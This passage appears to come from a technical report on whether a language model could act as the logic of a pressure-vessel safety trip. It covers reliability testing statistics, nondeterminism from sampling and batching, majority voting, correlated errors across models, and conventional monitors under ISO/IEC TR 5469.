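They call these times optimistic because a system with rare inputs usually takes longer to process each one, and because someone must also decide whether each answer was right. They exclude such slow systems as outside their subject. A trip that acts once in ten years is slower than any system in the table.

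Littlewood and Strigini (1993), in *Validation of Ultra-High Dependability for Software-based Systems*, reached a similar limit by a different method, Bayesian statistics, in which an assessor revises an initial belief about the failure rate as evidence arrives. If the assessor starts out knowing nothing and the system runs for *t* hours without failure, it has a 50 per cent chance of running for another *t* hours without failure. Such an assessor therefore needs to observe 10⁹ failure-free hours before the system has an even chance of completing another 10⁹. An assessor who needs a median time to failure of a million hours, but can test for only a thousand, must be nearly convinced of the million-hour figure before the test begins.

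Their data on a command and control system show that repairs improved reliability more and more slowly. Between the 40th and the 130th failure, total test time grew nearly twelvefold, while the estimated mean time to the next failure grew less than fourfold. Programmers tend to find the faults that cause frequent failures first, so later faults take longer to find and fixing them improves the program less.

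### What prior belief can save

Strong earlier evidence can shorten a campaign, and conservative Bayesian methods try to use it without asking the assessor for more than they can justify. Zhao lists them among the candidates for language models. In a simple version, the assessor states only one belief, that with probability θ the PFD is at most some small value ε. The method then assumes the worst case that this belief permits, in which the PFD is either exactly ε or just above the limit *p*. After *n* failure-free tests, the confidence that the PFD is within the limit is

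θ(1 − ε)ⁿ / [θ(1 − ε)ⁿ + (1 − θ)(1 − *p*)ⁿ]

For the vessel's logic, let *p* be 3.2 × 10⁻³ and ε be 3.2 × 10⁻⁴. The number of tests needed for 95 per cent confidence then depends on θ.

| Prior belief that the PFD is at most 3.2 × 10⁻⁴ | Failure-free tests needed |
|---|---|
| 90% | 260 |
| 50% | 1,020 |
| 10% | 1,780 |

The zero-failure rule requires 940 tests. A strong prior belief that the model meets the target cuts that number by nearly three quarters, and a weak one raises it. For a conventional controller, the belief can rest on a reviewed design and a record of similar controllers. There is little comparable evidence for a language model. Opus 5 went from rejecting every impossible design to accepting about half of them when Yang and Wang changed the form of the question, so even good results on a closely related task wouldn't justify a 90 per cent belief.

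### A campaign of 3,000 overpressures

Testers of a language model can run thousands of demands in a day. Suppose that the vessel's trip queries its model ten times while the pressure rises, and that each query contains 5,000 tokens of readings and log entries and gets a 200-token answer. Tokens are the short pieces of text by which developers bill. Suppose also that the developer charges $5 per million tokens read and $25 per million written. A query then costs three cents, and the failure-free campaigns cost the following amounts.

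| Campaign | Queries | Cost of the queries |
|---|---|---|
| 940 overpressures (the vessel's logic) | 9,400 | $280 |
| 3,000 overpressures (entry to SIL 3) | 30,000 | $900 |
| 30,000 overpressures (entry to SIL 4) | 300,000 | $9,000 |
| 3 × 10⁵ hours of burner control, one decision a minute (entry to SIL 1) | 18 million | $540,000 |
| 3 × 10⁸ hours of burner control, one decision a minute (entry to SIL 4) | 18 billion | $540 million |

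At five seconds a query, testing the 3,000 overpressures would take under two days, even if the queries ran one after another. The number of tests is therefore no obstacle for a function that acts at most once a year. It is an obstacle for continuous control at the higher safety integrity levels. Continuous control also has the separate difficulty that one burner setting affects the next.

If the model passes all 3,000 tests, the rule supports a claim that the PFD is below 10⁻³, well below the allowance of 3.2 × 10⁻³. The claim depends on the rule's conditions, most of which engineers can meet with some care.

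The tests must be run on the model that will be in service. Daniels and Tudor say that a reliability claim covers only the version tested, on the same hardware, and that any change voids the evidence unless someone can justify keeping it. For a language model, Zhao counts even the provider's routing of requests as part of the version, and cites a study that found substantial differences in behaviour between versions of ChatGPT only months apart. A trip that acts once in ten years would probably be running an untested model at the next overpressure, unless the operator had kept a frozen copy of the tested one.

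Repeating the campaign after each update would cost only another $900 in queries, provided the engineers generate new overpressures every time. If they reword the instructions to fix a failure and then rerun the old overpressures, the model will pass, but the 3,000 cases are no longer a random sample because the developers have already seen them. A good record with earlier versions doesn't make up for this. By Littlewood and Strigini's formula, an assessor who has seen ten out of ten versions meet the target, and has no other information, should put the chance that the eleventh will meet it at only 11/12.

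Tests can easily become dependent by accident. An engineer might write 300 overpressure scenarios and run each in ten wordings. If the model treats all ten wordings alike, the 3,000 runs count as only 300 tests and support a PFD of 10⁻² instead of 10⁻³. Zhao warns that 2,000 responses can hold much less information than 2,000 independent trials. Each test therefore needs a new scenario and a new session. Aghazadeh-Chakherlou and colleagues restrict HIP-LLM to that kind of use, because memory and tools make one task's outcome depend on the last. The trip must then also use new sessions in the plant, rather than a conversation that has been running for months.

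When a simulator produces the pressure, the test oracle is reliable and free, but cases from old logs need a judge. An expert who spent ten minutes on each of 3,000 cases would need 500 hours. At $100 an hour, that would cost $50,000, over fifty times as much as the queries. A second language model would be a cheaper judge. If it missed one in five dangerous failures at random, 3,750 clean results would give as much evidence as 3,000 from a judge that missed none. If it shared a blind spot with the model being tested, no number of clean results would be enough. Zhao notes that agreement between judges cannot reveal a bias they share.

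The first assumption to fail would be that the tests match the operational profile. Real overpressures are so rare that the engineer has to invent the test cases. A simulator can supply realistic pressure curves, but somebody has to write the operators' log entries, and nobody knows how often each kind of entry accompanies an overpressure. Suppose that the model makes only one kind of mistake: if the log wrongly attributes the reading to a faulty gauge, the model leaves the inlet open one time in five. If such logs accompany 2 per cent of real overpressures, the PFD is 4 × 10⁻³, which is over the allowance. A test campaign with the right proportions would include 60 such logs and produce about twelve failures. If the engineer never thought of these logs, the model would pass all 3,000 tests and appear four times safer than it is, and more tests of the same kind would not reveal the fault.

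The zero-failure rule also gives the amount of evidence needed to close this gap. In the worst case, the model fails on every kind of overpressure that the campaign left out. After 3,000 clean tests, the kinds it covered could still contribute up to 1.0 × 10⁻³ to the PFD. The allowance is 3.2 × 10⁻³, so the missing kinds may make up at most 0.22 per cent of real overpressures. To show that with 95 per cent confidence, the engineer would have to examine 3/0.0022, or about 1,360, real overpressures and find none of a missing kind. The limit on the covered kinds and the limit on the missing kinds each carry a 5 per cent risk of error, so the confidence in the combined result would be about 90 per cent. Removing the operators' log from the model's input would make the missing kinds much rarer, but it would also remove the reason for using a model. With the log left in, a company that owned a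 thousand such vessels would need almost 14 years to collect the 1,360 overpressures.

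## Does nondeterminism rule a model out?

A language model may close the inlet on one run and leave it open on the next, even if the readings and the log are identical, whereas a conventional controller responds to the same readings the same way every time. An operator can remove most of this variation, and functional safety already gives credit to parts that fail at random, so the variation alone is a weaker reason to disqualify a model from a safety function than some engineers think.

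### Where the variation comes from

To write each token, a language model calculates a score for every token that could come next. Software converts the scores into probabilities and picks one token at random, favouring the likelier ones. The probability of token *i* is

P(*i*) = e^(*z*ᵢ/*T*) / Σ e^(*z*ⱼ/*T*), summed over all tokens *j*

where *z*ᵢ is the token's score and *T* is the temperature, a setting that the user can often choose. Suppose only two answers are possible and "close" scores one point higher than "leave open". At a temperature of 1, the model answers "close" in 73 per cent of runs. At 0.5 it does so in 88 per cent, and at 0.1 in 99.995 per cent. At temperature zero the software simply takes the token with the highest score. According to *The Non-Determinism of Small LLMs* (2025), this makes the output deterministic, at least in theory.

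Random picks can also be made repeatable. A computer generates its random numbers from a starting value called a seed, and the same seed always gives the same numbers. *The Token Not Taken* (2026) distinguishes this randomness from numerical variation, which fixing the seed does not remove.

Operators who use a model through its developer's service may be unable to control the temperature. According to *Wrong and More Confident* (2026), OpenAI's reasoning models reject the setting, while DeepSeek's reasoning model accepts it but ignores it. *Specification Before Generation* (2026) requested temperature zero from five providers, two of which did not accept it for the models tested.

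The numerical variation comes from rounding. Computers store numbers with a limited number of digits, so the order of additions can change the result. In ordinary computer arithmetic, (0.1 + 10²⁰) − 10²⁰ gives 0, but 0.1 + (10²⁰ − 10²⁰) gives 0.1. *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference*, published by the AI company Thinking Machines Lab in September 2025, shows that the unpredictable finishing times of the many processors inside a graphics chip (GPU) are not the main reason the order varies, though many people assume they are. The company's researchers repeated the same matrix multiplication on a GPU 1,000 times, and every result was identical to the last bit.

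The cause is batching, in which a server processes requests from several users together to save time. The server's software adds numbers in a different order depending on the size of the batch, so a user's answer can depend on how many other people are using the service at that moment. LMSYS's *Towards Deterministic Inference in SGLang and Reproducible RL Training* (2025), about a widely used program for running models on servers, also identifies varying batch sizes as the largest source of variation.

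### Identical prompts at temperature zero

Thinking Machines Lab sent the prompt "Tell me about Richard Feynman" to Qwen3-235B, an open-weight model, 1,000 times at temperature zero and got 80 different texts. All 1,000 responses were identical for the first 102 tokens. From the next token, 992 gave Feynman's birthplace as "Queens, New York" and eight gave it as "New York City", both of which are correct.

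Batching can change a model's top token when two tokens have nearly equal scores. *How Much Determinism Can Fine-Tuning Buy?* (Nagisettygari and Sindiramutty, 2026) compared 32,640 predictions that a small model made on inputs run alone with its predictions on the same inputs in a batch of 32. The top token changed in 62 cases (0.19 per cent), and in all of them the two leading scores were less than 0.05 apart. Repeating the unbatched run changed nothing.

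At a rate of 0.19 per cent per token, a text of 500 tokens has a 61 per cent chance of at least one change, if the changes are independent. Gond, Kamath and colleagues (2026), in *LLM-42*, ran 350 requests one at a time and then again with varying batches. The two versions of a text often agreed for hundreds of tokens, but had little in common after the first difference. A trip that asks the model for a single word is much less exposed to this than one that lets the model write out its reasoning first.

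Different texts may still lead to the same decision. Lee (2026), in *Cross-Model Consistency of AI-Generated Exercise Prescriptions*, asked three models for exercise plans for six people, 20 times per person at temperature zero. Each model wrote 120 plans, of which 120 were distinct for GPT-4.1, 84 for Claude Sonnet 4.6 and 33 for Gemini 2.5 Flash. Yet GPT-4.1's plans were the most alike in meaning, with an average similarity of 0.955 out of 1. Some of the differences may come from the method, because Lee had another model extract each plan from the reply before comparing them.

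In *Detent*, Xin, Feng and colleagues (2026) counted changed answers, which is closer to what a trip's designer needs. Changing only the load on the server changed the answer to 33 of 1,319 school mathematics problems, or 2.5 per cent. The logic in the vessel's trip is allowed to fail in at most 0.32 per cent of demands. The two figures are not directly comparable, since a changed answer may go from wrong to right and mathematics problems take more steps than a decision about a valve. But the variation is too large to ignore in a safety function.

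### Making the answers repeat

Thinking Machines Lab rewrote the calculation routines so that they add each request's numbers in the same order whatever the batch size. All 1,000 texts about Feynman were then identical. Later researchers have mostly tried to reduce the overhead of this approach. In Gond and colleagues' system, the server writes text in the usual fast way, recalculates it in blocks of a fixed size and discards everything after the first mismatch. *CoRun* (2026) describes a system that keeps the shape of each calculation fixed, and Xin and colleagues fix in advance the few settings through which the batch affects the choice of routine. The studies measure overhead differently.

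| Method | Reported cost or gain | Source |
|---|---|---|
| Rewritten routines | 1,000 requests take 42 seconds instead of 26 | Thinking Machines Lab |
| Deterministic mode of the SGLang server program | 24 to 36% less output per second; 56% less if one request in eleven needs it | Gond and colleagues |
| Check and recalculate | 2% less output per second if one request in eleven needs it | Gond and colleagues |
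| Fixed calculation shapes | 15 to 324% more output per second than rewritten routines | *CoRun* |
| Settings fixed in advance | 1.04 to 1.17 times the usual time per token, against up to 10.3 times for existing deterministic modes | Xin and colleagues |
| 32-bit instead of 16-bit numbers | about twice the memory and computation | Nagisettygari and Sindiramutty |

Nagisettygari and Sindiramutty also tried to remove the variation through training that penalised near-ties between the two most likely tokens. The share of texts that changed with the batch fell from 53.8 to 38.1 per cent, and accuracy fell by 1.3 to 2.9 percentage points.

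These overheads matter to a company that serves thousands of users at once. The vessel's trip would query its model at most about once a second, and an operator with its own copy of the model could process each request alone. Gond and colleagues point out that a server is already deterministic if its batches don't vary. They reject this option because it wastes most of the hardware's capacity, but a trip does not need that capacity.

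The operator would also have to keep the hardware and software unchanged. Thinking Machines Lab notes that a different GPU type or software version may give a different result, even if each one gives the same result every time. A technician who replaces a failed GPU with a newer type may therefore change the trip's behaviour.

A quick repeatability check can also miss nondeterminism. For one model, Nagisettygari and Sindiramutty found that batch size made no difference at a text length of 512 tokens, but at 384 tokens more than half of the predictions had slightly different scores in batches of 8 or 16. An operator who tested only the longer text would miss the problem.

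### The argument from nondeterminism

Chambers (2025), in *AI Hallucination Cases*, a post to a mailing list on system safety, argues that traditional methods cannot validate language models because the models are nondeterministic. He bases this on an answer from Google's Gemini and says he is assuming that Gemini was not hallucinating. He was replying to Peter Ladkin, who had pointed instead to the software requirements of IEC 61508. None of the people Ladkin knew who were working on the standard's next edition saw any way for a deep neural network to meet them.

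Randomness alone does not rule a model out, because engineers give credit to valves and sensors that fail at random, provided there is a limit on how often they fail. Suppose one model is repeatable and always mishandles the same 1 in 500 overpressures, while another has a 1 in 500 chance of failing on any overpressure. Averaged over all demands, both have a PFD of 2 × 10⁻³. Each has a 15 per cent chance of passing 940 different overpressures in a row, so the zero-failure rule works equally well for both. Ladkin and Littlewood stated their conditions for deterministic software, but the arithmetic also holds for a random model if its failures in separate tests are independent.

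The comparison with valves is also weak because valves of one kind fail at a fairly steady rate, while a model's chance of a wrong answer can change with every log entry. Random sampling is easier to handle than this variation, because anyone who runs the model can read the probabilities it assigns to "close" and "leave open" for a given input. Nobody can say in advance what those probabilities will be for the next input.

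ISO/IEC TR 5469 supports this reading. According to the Bureau of Indian Standards text, many trained systems are deterministic, meaning they always give the same output for the same input, but their output seems probabilistic because nobody can fully describe the environment in which they work. The text suggests extending to these systems the statistical assumptions that engineers already make about random hardware failures and software with a record of operation, an approach it calls relatively novel. An assessor treats the system as a mathematical model with probabilistic behaviour and calculates a confidence limit on its error rate. This limit is not a hard upper bound, and it assumes that the test data sufficiently resemble the data in service.

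### What randomness costs a tester

The argument from nondeterminism is stronger when it concerns testing. Engineers normally rerun a set of test scenarios after every change. A repeatable system that passes a scenario will keep passing it until someone changes the system, but a random model may pass on one run and fail on the next with no change.

Suppose a model leaves the inlet open in 3 of 1,000 runs on a particular overpressure. A single test will almost certainly miss this, and a tester needs about 1,000 runs to have a 95 per cent chance of seeing it. At the earlier price of 30 cents per simulated overpressure, those runs cost $300. Testing 100 such scenarios would cost $30,000 after every update, compared with $30 for a repeatable model. Many plants could afford this, but the cost rises with the number of scenarios, and a short test after an update would give very little evidence that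 such failures are rare.

Randomness also makes failures harder to investigate. If the vessel's inlet stays open during an overpressure, engineers will want to rerun the model on the recorded readings and log. A random model may then close the inlet, and they would not know whether it first failed by chance or because the replay differed from the real event. Gond and colleagues list safety audits and tests after software changes among the tasks that need identical results.

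Functional safety does not require everything to be perfectly repeatable, however. In an example from the Bureau of Indian Standards text, testers run the final on-site test of a safety stop several times to show that the results, which may vary from run to run, stay within a set limit. For a model's yes-or-no decision, the corresponding limit is a failure probability.

### Two wordings and one repeatable model

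A model without randomness can still treat similar inputs differently. Suppose the operator runs its own copy at temperature zero and processes one request at a time. Each hypothetical log entry below accompanies a real overpressure, and the readings are identical in every case.

| Log entry | Probability of "close" | Inlet left open in 1,000 runs at temperature 1 | Inlet left open in 1,000 runs at temperature zero |
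|---|---|---|---|
| "Pressure rising, cause unknown" | 99% | about 10 | 0 |
| "Gauge reads high, technician called" | 52% | about 480 | 0 |
| "Technician called, gauge reads high" | 49% | about 510 | 1,000 |

Temperature zero removes the ten failures on the plain entry. The other two entries differ only in word order, and at temperature zero the model always gets one right and the other wrong. If operators use both wordings equally often, the failure rate across the two is 50 per cent at temperature zero and 49.5 per cent with sampling.

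Repeatability can also hide how close the model is to an error. A tester who runs "Gauge reads high, technician called" 1,000 times at temperature zero sees 1,000 correct answers, even if the model favors the correct answer by only 52 to 48. A handful of runs with sampling would show that the model was almost guessing. The scores behind that split differ by only 0.08. Nagisettygari and Sindiramutty found that the batch typically shifted the gap between the leading scores by about as much in a small model that used a common 16-bit number format. A change in load on a shared server could therefore reverse the answer.

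The interlock test, which Taukoor and colleagues ran at a temperature of 0.1, had a similar result. With the rules and the readings in the prompt, Mistral 7B gave the same answer all five times in 49 of the 50 cases, but it got only 28 of the 50 right. On the 87 commands to bypass a protection, adding the machine's rules to the prompt changed 21 of its verdicts. Thirteen correctly became denials, and eight became permissions.

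A good test measures the effects of randomness and wording separately. *Semantic repeatability and reproducibility of GPT-5 and Gemini 3 Flash* (2026) reports a test in which each model answered 15 questions about H5N1 bird flu 30 times each. Each model also answered five reworded versions of every question, again 30 times each. The repeats show the effect of randomness, and the differences between versions show the effect of wording.

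### What remains without the randomness

A guarantee that identical inputs give identical answers is of little use if the inputs never recur. Two overpressures will hardly ever produce the same pressure readings, let alone the same 5,000 tokens of readings and log entries. The vessel's conventional controller does not have this problem, because its code responds the same way to every reading above the limit.

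The Bureau of Indian Standards text says testers of trained systems should check that results stay stable across variations that a person would put in the same group. The testers must first decide which variations belong together. For the pressure readings, the limit determines the groups. For the log, somebody would have to write down which entries mean the same thing and which ones justify keeping the inlet open. The model lacks this specification. Inputs unlike the training data are harder still, because a correct answer then depends on the model's untested ability to generalise. Small disturbances can also matter, and the text warns that noise already present in an input may noticeably change a model's output.

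Randomness therefore explains why a test may not pass twice, why engineers cannot reproduce some failures, and why other users' requests can affect the output. An operator with its own frozen copy of the model can eliminate all three problems, with drawbacks that are acceptable for a trip. The vessel's owner would still need as much evidence, because a repeatable model has to respond correctly to as many new overpressures as a random one.

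## Can voting, diverse models or a conventional monitor close the gap?

When one shutdown valve fails too often, engineers fit a second. An operator could add similar redundancy to a language model by running it several times and taking a vote, running several different models, or adding a conventional device that blocks its dangerous answers. Redundancy helps only if the channels do not all fail on the same demands, and language models often fail on the same ones.

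### Several runs of one model

Suppose a model always mishandles 1 per cent of overpressures and gets each of the others wrong in 1 per cent of runs, at random. A single run then fails on 0.01 + 0.99 × 0.01, or about 2 per cent of demands. If the trip runs the model five times and follows the majority, at least three runs must be wrong for the vote to fail. For an overpressure with random errors, that probability is

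10 × 0.01³ × 0.99² + 5 × 0.01⁴ × 0.99 + 0.01⁵ ≈ 10⁻⁵

| Runs in the vote | Failures from random errors | Failures on inputs the model always gets wrong | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.99% | 1% | 1.99% |
| 3 | 0.03% | 1% | 1.03% |
| 5 | 0.001% | 1% | 1.001% |

Five runs remove nearly all the random errors and halve the total. Further runs don't help, so the model's error rate never falls to the 0.32 per cent allowed for the logic in the vessel's trip.

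In *When More Sampling Hurts*, Bay and Yearick (2026) prove the general result that, as the number of runs grows, the vote settles on the model's most common answer, whether or not it is right. For a one-word answer, that is the one the model would give at temperature zero. In the earlier example of two log entries that differed only in word order, a single run left the inlet open 48 per cent of the time for one wording and 51 per cent for the other. A majority vote of 1,001 runs would leave it open about 10 per cent of the time for the first wording and 74 per cent for the second.

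Bay and Yearick also analysed published logs in which Meta's Llama 3 models answered each of a set of school mathematics problems 10,000 times. The smaller model was right in 77 per cent of single runs, and its accuracy with voting levelled off at 87 per cent. Voting raised the larger model's accuracy from 93 to 97 per cent. Nearly every problem got at least one correct answer in the 10,000 runs, but voting cannot select that answer if a wrong one is more common.

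Voting helps less with a trip decision than with a mathematics test. On a harder set of problems, voting raised a very small Llama model's score from 27 to 45 per cent, although the model solved only 20 per cent of the problems in more than half of its runs. Its wrong answers were scattered over many values, so the right one could win with a minority of the votes. A trip decision has only two choices, "close" and "leave open", so the right answer needs a majority.

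The interlock test shows the same limit for industrial commands. Taukoor and colleagues' counts imply that at least 21 of Mistral 7B's 22 wrong verdicts and 6 of Qwen's 7 were unanimous.

Voting may help more with needless shutdowns, such as the ten or so a week in the earlier example. If those errors are random, requiring a majority of five runs would cut them to one in 190 years. A more cautious rule that lets any one of the five runs close the inlet would increase them to about fifty a week.

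### A million steps without an error

Voting can achieve very low error rates when the task suits it. *Solving a Million-Step LLM Task with Zero Errors* (Meyerson, Paolo and colleagues, 2025) describes MAKER, a system that solved the Towers of Hanoi puzzle with 20 disks. The player moves a stack of disks from one peg to another, one disk at a time, and never puts a larger disk on a smaller one. The shortest solution takes 2²⁰ − 1 = 1,048,575 moves. Each vote on a move came from a separate call to GPT-4.1 mini, a small OpenAI model, and MAKER kept collecting votes until one answer was three votes ahead of every other.

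If the right answer comes up with probability *p* and a single wrong answer takes the rest, the right one wins with probability

1 / (1 + ((1 − *p*)/*p*)ᵏ)

where *k* is the required lead. At an error rate of one in 1,000 and a lead of three, the vote picks the wrong move about once in a billion moves. The chance of any error in the whole puzzle is then about 0.1 per cent, whereas single answers would produce about 1,000 errors. MAKER made none. If each move counted as an independent demand, the zero-failure rule would support a failure probability below 3 × 10⁻⁶, which is beyond the SIL 4 band.

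The researchers had chosen a task with almost no inputs that the model always gets wrong. The prompt contained the winning strategy, and each call received only the current position and the previous move. Every move had exactly one right answer, so a program could count identical answers as votes. In a pilot, the model attempted each of 10,000 randomly chosen moves twice and never got the same move wrong both times.

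Some errors were still correlated. More moves than expected had two wrong answers in the first two votes, and MAKER reduced the number of such moves by discarding answers that were badly formatted or too long. Answers longer than about 700 tokens were wrong roughly one time in ten. One move needed 18 votes. In two sample answers, the model mistook the bottom disk on a peg for the top one. The two answers recorded the resulting position differently, so they counted as votes for different answers even though the mistake was the same.

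Meyerson and colleagues acknowledge that a short program can solve the puzzle, which they used to study how reliably models carry out instructions. Their condition for success is that no wrong answer is more likely than the right one. In the vessel's trip, a log that wrongly blames the gauge may make a wrong answer the most likely one, and adding votes would then make that answer more likely to win.

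### Common cause failures and the beta factor

Three different models might do better than three runs of one, because an input that misleads one model need not mislead the others. Suppose each model is wrong on 2 per cent of overpressures and the trip follows the majority. If the models fail independently, the vote fails with probability

3 × 0.02² × 0.98 + 0.02³ ≈ 0.0012

This is 0.12 per cent, well within the vessel's allowance. But engineers don't assume full independence for valves and sensors. They use the beta factor, β, the share of a channel's dangerous failures that come from a cause affecting all the channels. In Lundteigen's figures for the vessel's trip, β was 5 per cent for the sensors and 10 per cent for the valves. Even at 5 per cent, common causes account for about three quarters of the three sensors' PFD.

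If β is 30 per cent for the three models, shared failures defeat all of them on 0.3 × 0.02 = 0.6 per cent of demands. Each model also fails independently on another 1.4 per cent, so the total is about

0.006 + 3 × 0.014² × 0.986 + 0.014³ ≈ 0.0066

| Share of failures in common (β) | Failure probability of the vote |
|---|---|
| 0 | 0.12% |
| 10% | 0.30% |
| 30% | 0.66% |
| 60% | 1.2% |
| 100% | 2% |

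The vote's failure probability is at least β times that of one channel, so with β at 30 per cent, voting reduces it by at most a factor of 3.3, however many channels the designer adds. These three models could meet the vessel's allowance only if β were below about 11 per cent.

### Independently written programs

Software engineers studied this problem long before language models. In N-version programming, several teams write programs from the same specification without contact with each other, and the programs vote on each output. In 1986 John Knight and Nancy Leveson tested whether such programs fail independently. *N-Version Programming with Coding Agents* (Ron, Baudry and Monperrus, 2026) describes their experiment. Twenty-seven students at two universities each wrote a program that decides from radar data whether to launch an interceptor missile. Every program had to pass 200 tests before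 the researchers ran it on a million random inputs. Programs failed on the same input far more often than independence predicts, and a few kinds of mistake, mostly in the geometry, caused most of the joint failures.

Joint failures are common because some inputs are hard for every program. Let θ(*x*) be the chance that a randomly chosen program fails on input *x*. The chance that two programs both fail is the average of θ(*x*)², which is larger than the square of the average θ(*x*) whenever some inputs are harder than others. Two runs of the example model that always mishandles 1 per cent of overpressures both fail on about 1 per cent of demands. If the runs failed independently, both would fail on 0.04 per cent.

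If the two channels come from different methods, the probability that both fail is the product of their average failure probabilities plus the covariance of their failure tendencies. *Effectiveness of LLM-based Software Diversity for Reliability Improvement* (2026) credits Littlewood and Miller with making the role of this covariance explicit. The covariance is large when the same inputs are hard for both methods. It is negative when one method does well on the inputs where the other does badly, and the two channels would then fail together less often than independent channels.

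Ron and colleagues repeated the 1986 experiment with programs written by AI coding agents. They combined five coding tools, 23 models and three programming languages into 69 configurations, of which 48 produced a program that passed the 200 tests. On a million random inputs, two or more programs failed together 429 times, compared with the 115 expected if the programs failed independently. The joint failures occurred across languages and tools, and many came from hard or ambiguous passages in the specification.

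Voting still reduced the average number of failed inputs from 387 for a single program to 131 for a majority of three. Of the 17,296 possible groups of three, 11,844 had no failures. If the programs had failed independently, the groups would have averaged less than one failure each, so the measured threefold reduction is about what a β of one third would produce.

Counts of joint failures can also miss a shared cause, because failures that look different may have the same underlying fault. The two wrong answers with the misread disk in the Towers of Hanoi experiment are an example. *A Systematic Methodology for Evaluating Failure Independence in LLM-Generated Code* (2026) therefore adds a manual search for common patterns in the underlying faults.

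### Do different language models make the same mistakes?

In the agent experiment, models wrote the programs in advance and conventional code produced the outputs, but models that answer directly also share errors. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) examined pairs of models that had both answered a multiple-choice question wrongly. On one leaderboard, with 71 models, pairs chose the same wrong answer 60 per cent of the time, against 33 per cent by chance. On another, with 349 models, the figure was 42 per cent, against 13 per cent by chance. Models from the same company or with the same basic design chose the same wrong answer more often.

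More accurate models also shared more of their errors, even when they came from different companies and had different designs. Using more accurate models in the channels may therefore reduce each channel's failure probability but increase β. The study does not give a value of β for a trip, because it measures whether two models choose the same wrong answer when both are wrong. A trip decision has only two possible answers, so two models that are both wrong would always agree, and the designer needs to know how often both are wrong.

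Other measurements come closer to that.

- In *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026), a majority vote of 15 models answered 84.3 per cent of legal questions correctly, while the best single model answered 90.5 per cent. At least one of the 15 was right on 98.4 per cent of the questions. Part of the shortfall may be due to weaker models outvoting the best one, but the models that failed on a question chose the same wrong option 87 per cent of the time.
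- *The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026) compared forecasts by GPT-4o, Claude and Gemini on 568 questions. The correlations between their errors ranged from 0.74 to 0.82, while those between human forecasters are typically 0.1 to 0.3. Some of the correlation probably comes from events that would surprise any forecaster.
- Bay and Yearick cite a study of nine models that judged other models' answers. The average correlation between their errors was about 0.39.

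A standard formula from survey statistics converts such a correlation, ρ, into an effective number of independent votes:

*n* / (1 + (*n* − 1)ρ) = 9 / (1 + 8 × 0.39) ≈ 2.2

The nine judges therefore provided about as much information as two independent ones. When errors are rare, a correlation of 0.39 means that roughly 39 per cent of one model's failures coincide with failures of another. If the vessel's three models had a β of that size, their vote would fail on 0.8 per cent of overpressures, two and a half times the allowance.

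These results conflict with an assumption in ISO/IEC TR 5469. According to the Bureau of Indian Standards text, developers can train several models independently so that they are unlikely to err on the same test cases. The text recommends diversity in teams, labelling rules, problem formulations, training data, hardware and sensors. Different companies' language models are built by different teams, but their training texts overlap. All three models in the vessel's trip would also read the same log, so a misleading entry could cause them all to err, whichever models the operator buys.

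An engineer can avoid assuming that the models fail independently by testing the vote as one system, but this takes more tests. If the engineer assumed independence, 150 overpressures without a failure would show that each model fails less than 2 per cent of the time, and the engineer could calculate the 0.12 per cent for the vote from that. Without the assumption, the engineer would need about 2,500 failure-free overpressures to support 0.12 per cent directly. Showing that the vote meets the vessel's own allowance would take 940, the same number as for a single model.

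### A conventional monitor

Clause 10.2 of ISO/IEC TR 5469 describes three architectures for systems with AI components. One uses redundant models with a voter, and the other two add a conventional function that detects or prevents dangerous behaviour.

In the architecture with a back-up function, a detector monitors the AI component and switches to a simpler non-AI function when something looks wrong. The back-up may be another controller or a power-off. For the vessel, the back-up would close the inlet. The detector can check the component's inputs, internal signals or outputs. Input checks look for situations unlike the training data, but according to the Bureau of Indian Standards text, simple limits on individual values are unlikely to find the gaps when there are many inputs. A log of several thousand tokens is an extreme case of having many inputs. The component's confidence is a poor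 indicator of whether it is right, because classifiers are often confident when they are wrong.

Checking the output against a known boundary is a well-established method. For the vessel's trip, the detector would look for the answer "leave open" while the pressure is above the limit. To do this, it must compare the pressure with the limit, which is the only comparison the conventional controller made.

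In the architecture with a supervisor, a non-AI function lets the AI component act freely, but only within a safe range. This suits a model that adjusts settings, such as the agents in *Narrow and Deep*, whose commands ordinary software checked. The range has to allow for the plant's delays. If the inlet takes five seconds to close and the pressure can rise by 0.2 bar a second, the supervisor must act at least 1 bar below the dangerous pressure. Control engineers use methods such as barrier functions to calculate the states from which a conventional controller can still keep the plant safe.

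The Bureau of Indian Standards text warns that simple limits may constrain an AI component so tightly that it only imitates the limiter, which removes the benefit of using AI.

A monitor may contain AI, but developers must then justify its independence from the component it checks. Walker, Rothon and colleagues (2024), in *Safety Monitoring for Large Language Models*, built one for a model that advises maintenance crews at offshore wind farms. It converts each sentence of advice into a list of numbers and measures how close it is to a collection of unsafe sentences. Because the team had little access to real maintenance data, they used ChatGPT to write the 2,400 test sentences and label them safe or unsafe, and nobody had validated them for the industry. An assessor would need the same kind of evidence for this monitor as for the model.

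In the plant simulation by Vyas and Mercangöz, fixed rules were also a better check on the smallest model's proposals than a second call to the same model.

### Which component earns the credit

Suppose the vessel's trip has both a conventional controller, with a PFD of 0.44 × 10⁻³, and a language model that misses 5 × 10⁻³ of overpressures. The sensors and valves add 1.79 × 10⁻³. The table gives the PFD of the whole trip, in units of 10⁻³, for different ways of combining the controller and the model, assuming that they fail independently.

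| Logic of the trip | Logic alone | Whole trip |
|---|---|---|
| Controller only | 0.44 | 2.23 |
| Either one can close the inlet | 0.002 | 1.79 |
| Either one can close the inlet, but the model misses every overpressure | 0.44 | 2.23 |
| The inlet closes only if both agree | 5.4 | 7.2 |
| Requirement | | 5.00 |

When either the controller or the model can close the inlet, the trip meets its target even if the model never detects an overpressure. The analysis can therefore credit all of the logic's risk reduction to the controller. Crediting the model as well would gain only 0.44 × 10⁻³ and would require showing that it fails independently of the controller.

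If a shutdown requires a signal from both the model and the controller, the model can block it. The model's errors then add to the controller's, and the trip misses its target. This arrangement needs a model with a proven PFD and the systematic capability that the standard requires of any logic in the trip.

The veto is also the main reason to want a model that reads the operators' log, because the model could recognise a faulty gauge and prevent a needless shutdown. It cannot prevent a shutdown if a controller closes the inlet whenever the measured pressure passes the limit, but it could still close the inlet earlier, for example when the log describes a blocked outlet.

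A model outside the trip can still affect how reliable the trip must be. Suppose the model controls the outlet valve and causes one dangerous rise in pressure a year, where the ordinary control system caused one in ten years. To meet the tolerable rate of 5 × 10⁻⁴ a year, the trip then needs a PFD of 5 × 10⁻⁴, which is SIL 3. The trip with the conventional controller has a PFD of 2.23 × 10⁻³, so it would allow more than four times as many overpressures as the company tolerates.

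## What does ISO/IEC TR 5469 allow, and where does a language model fall in it?

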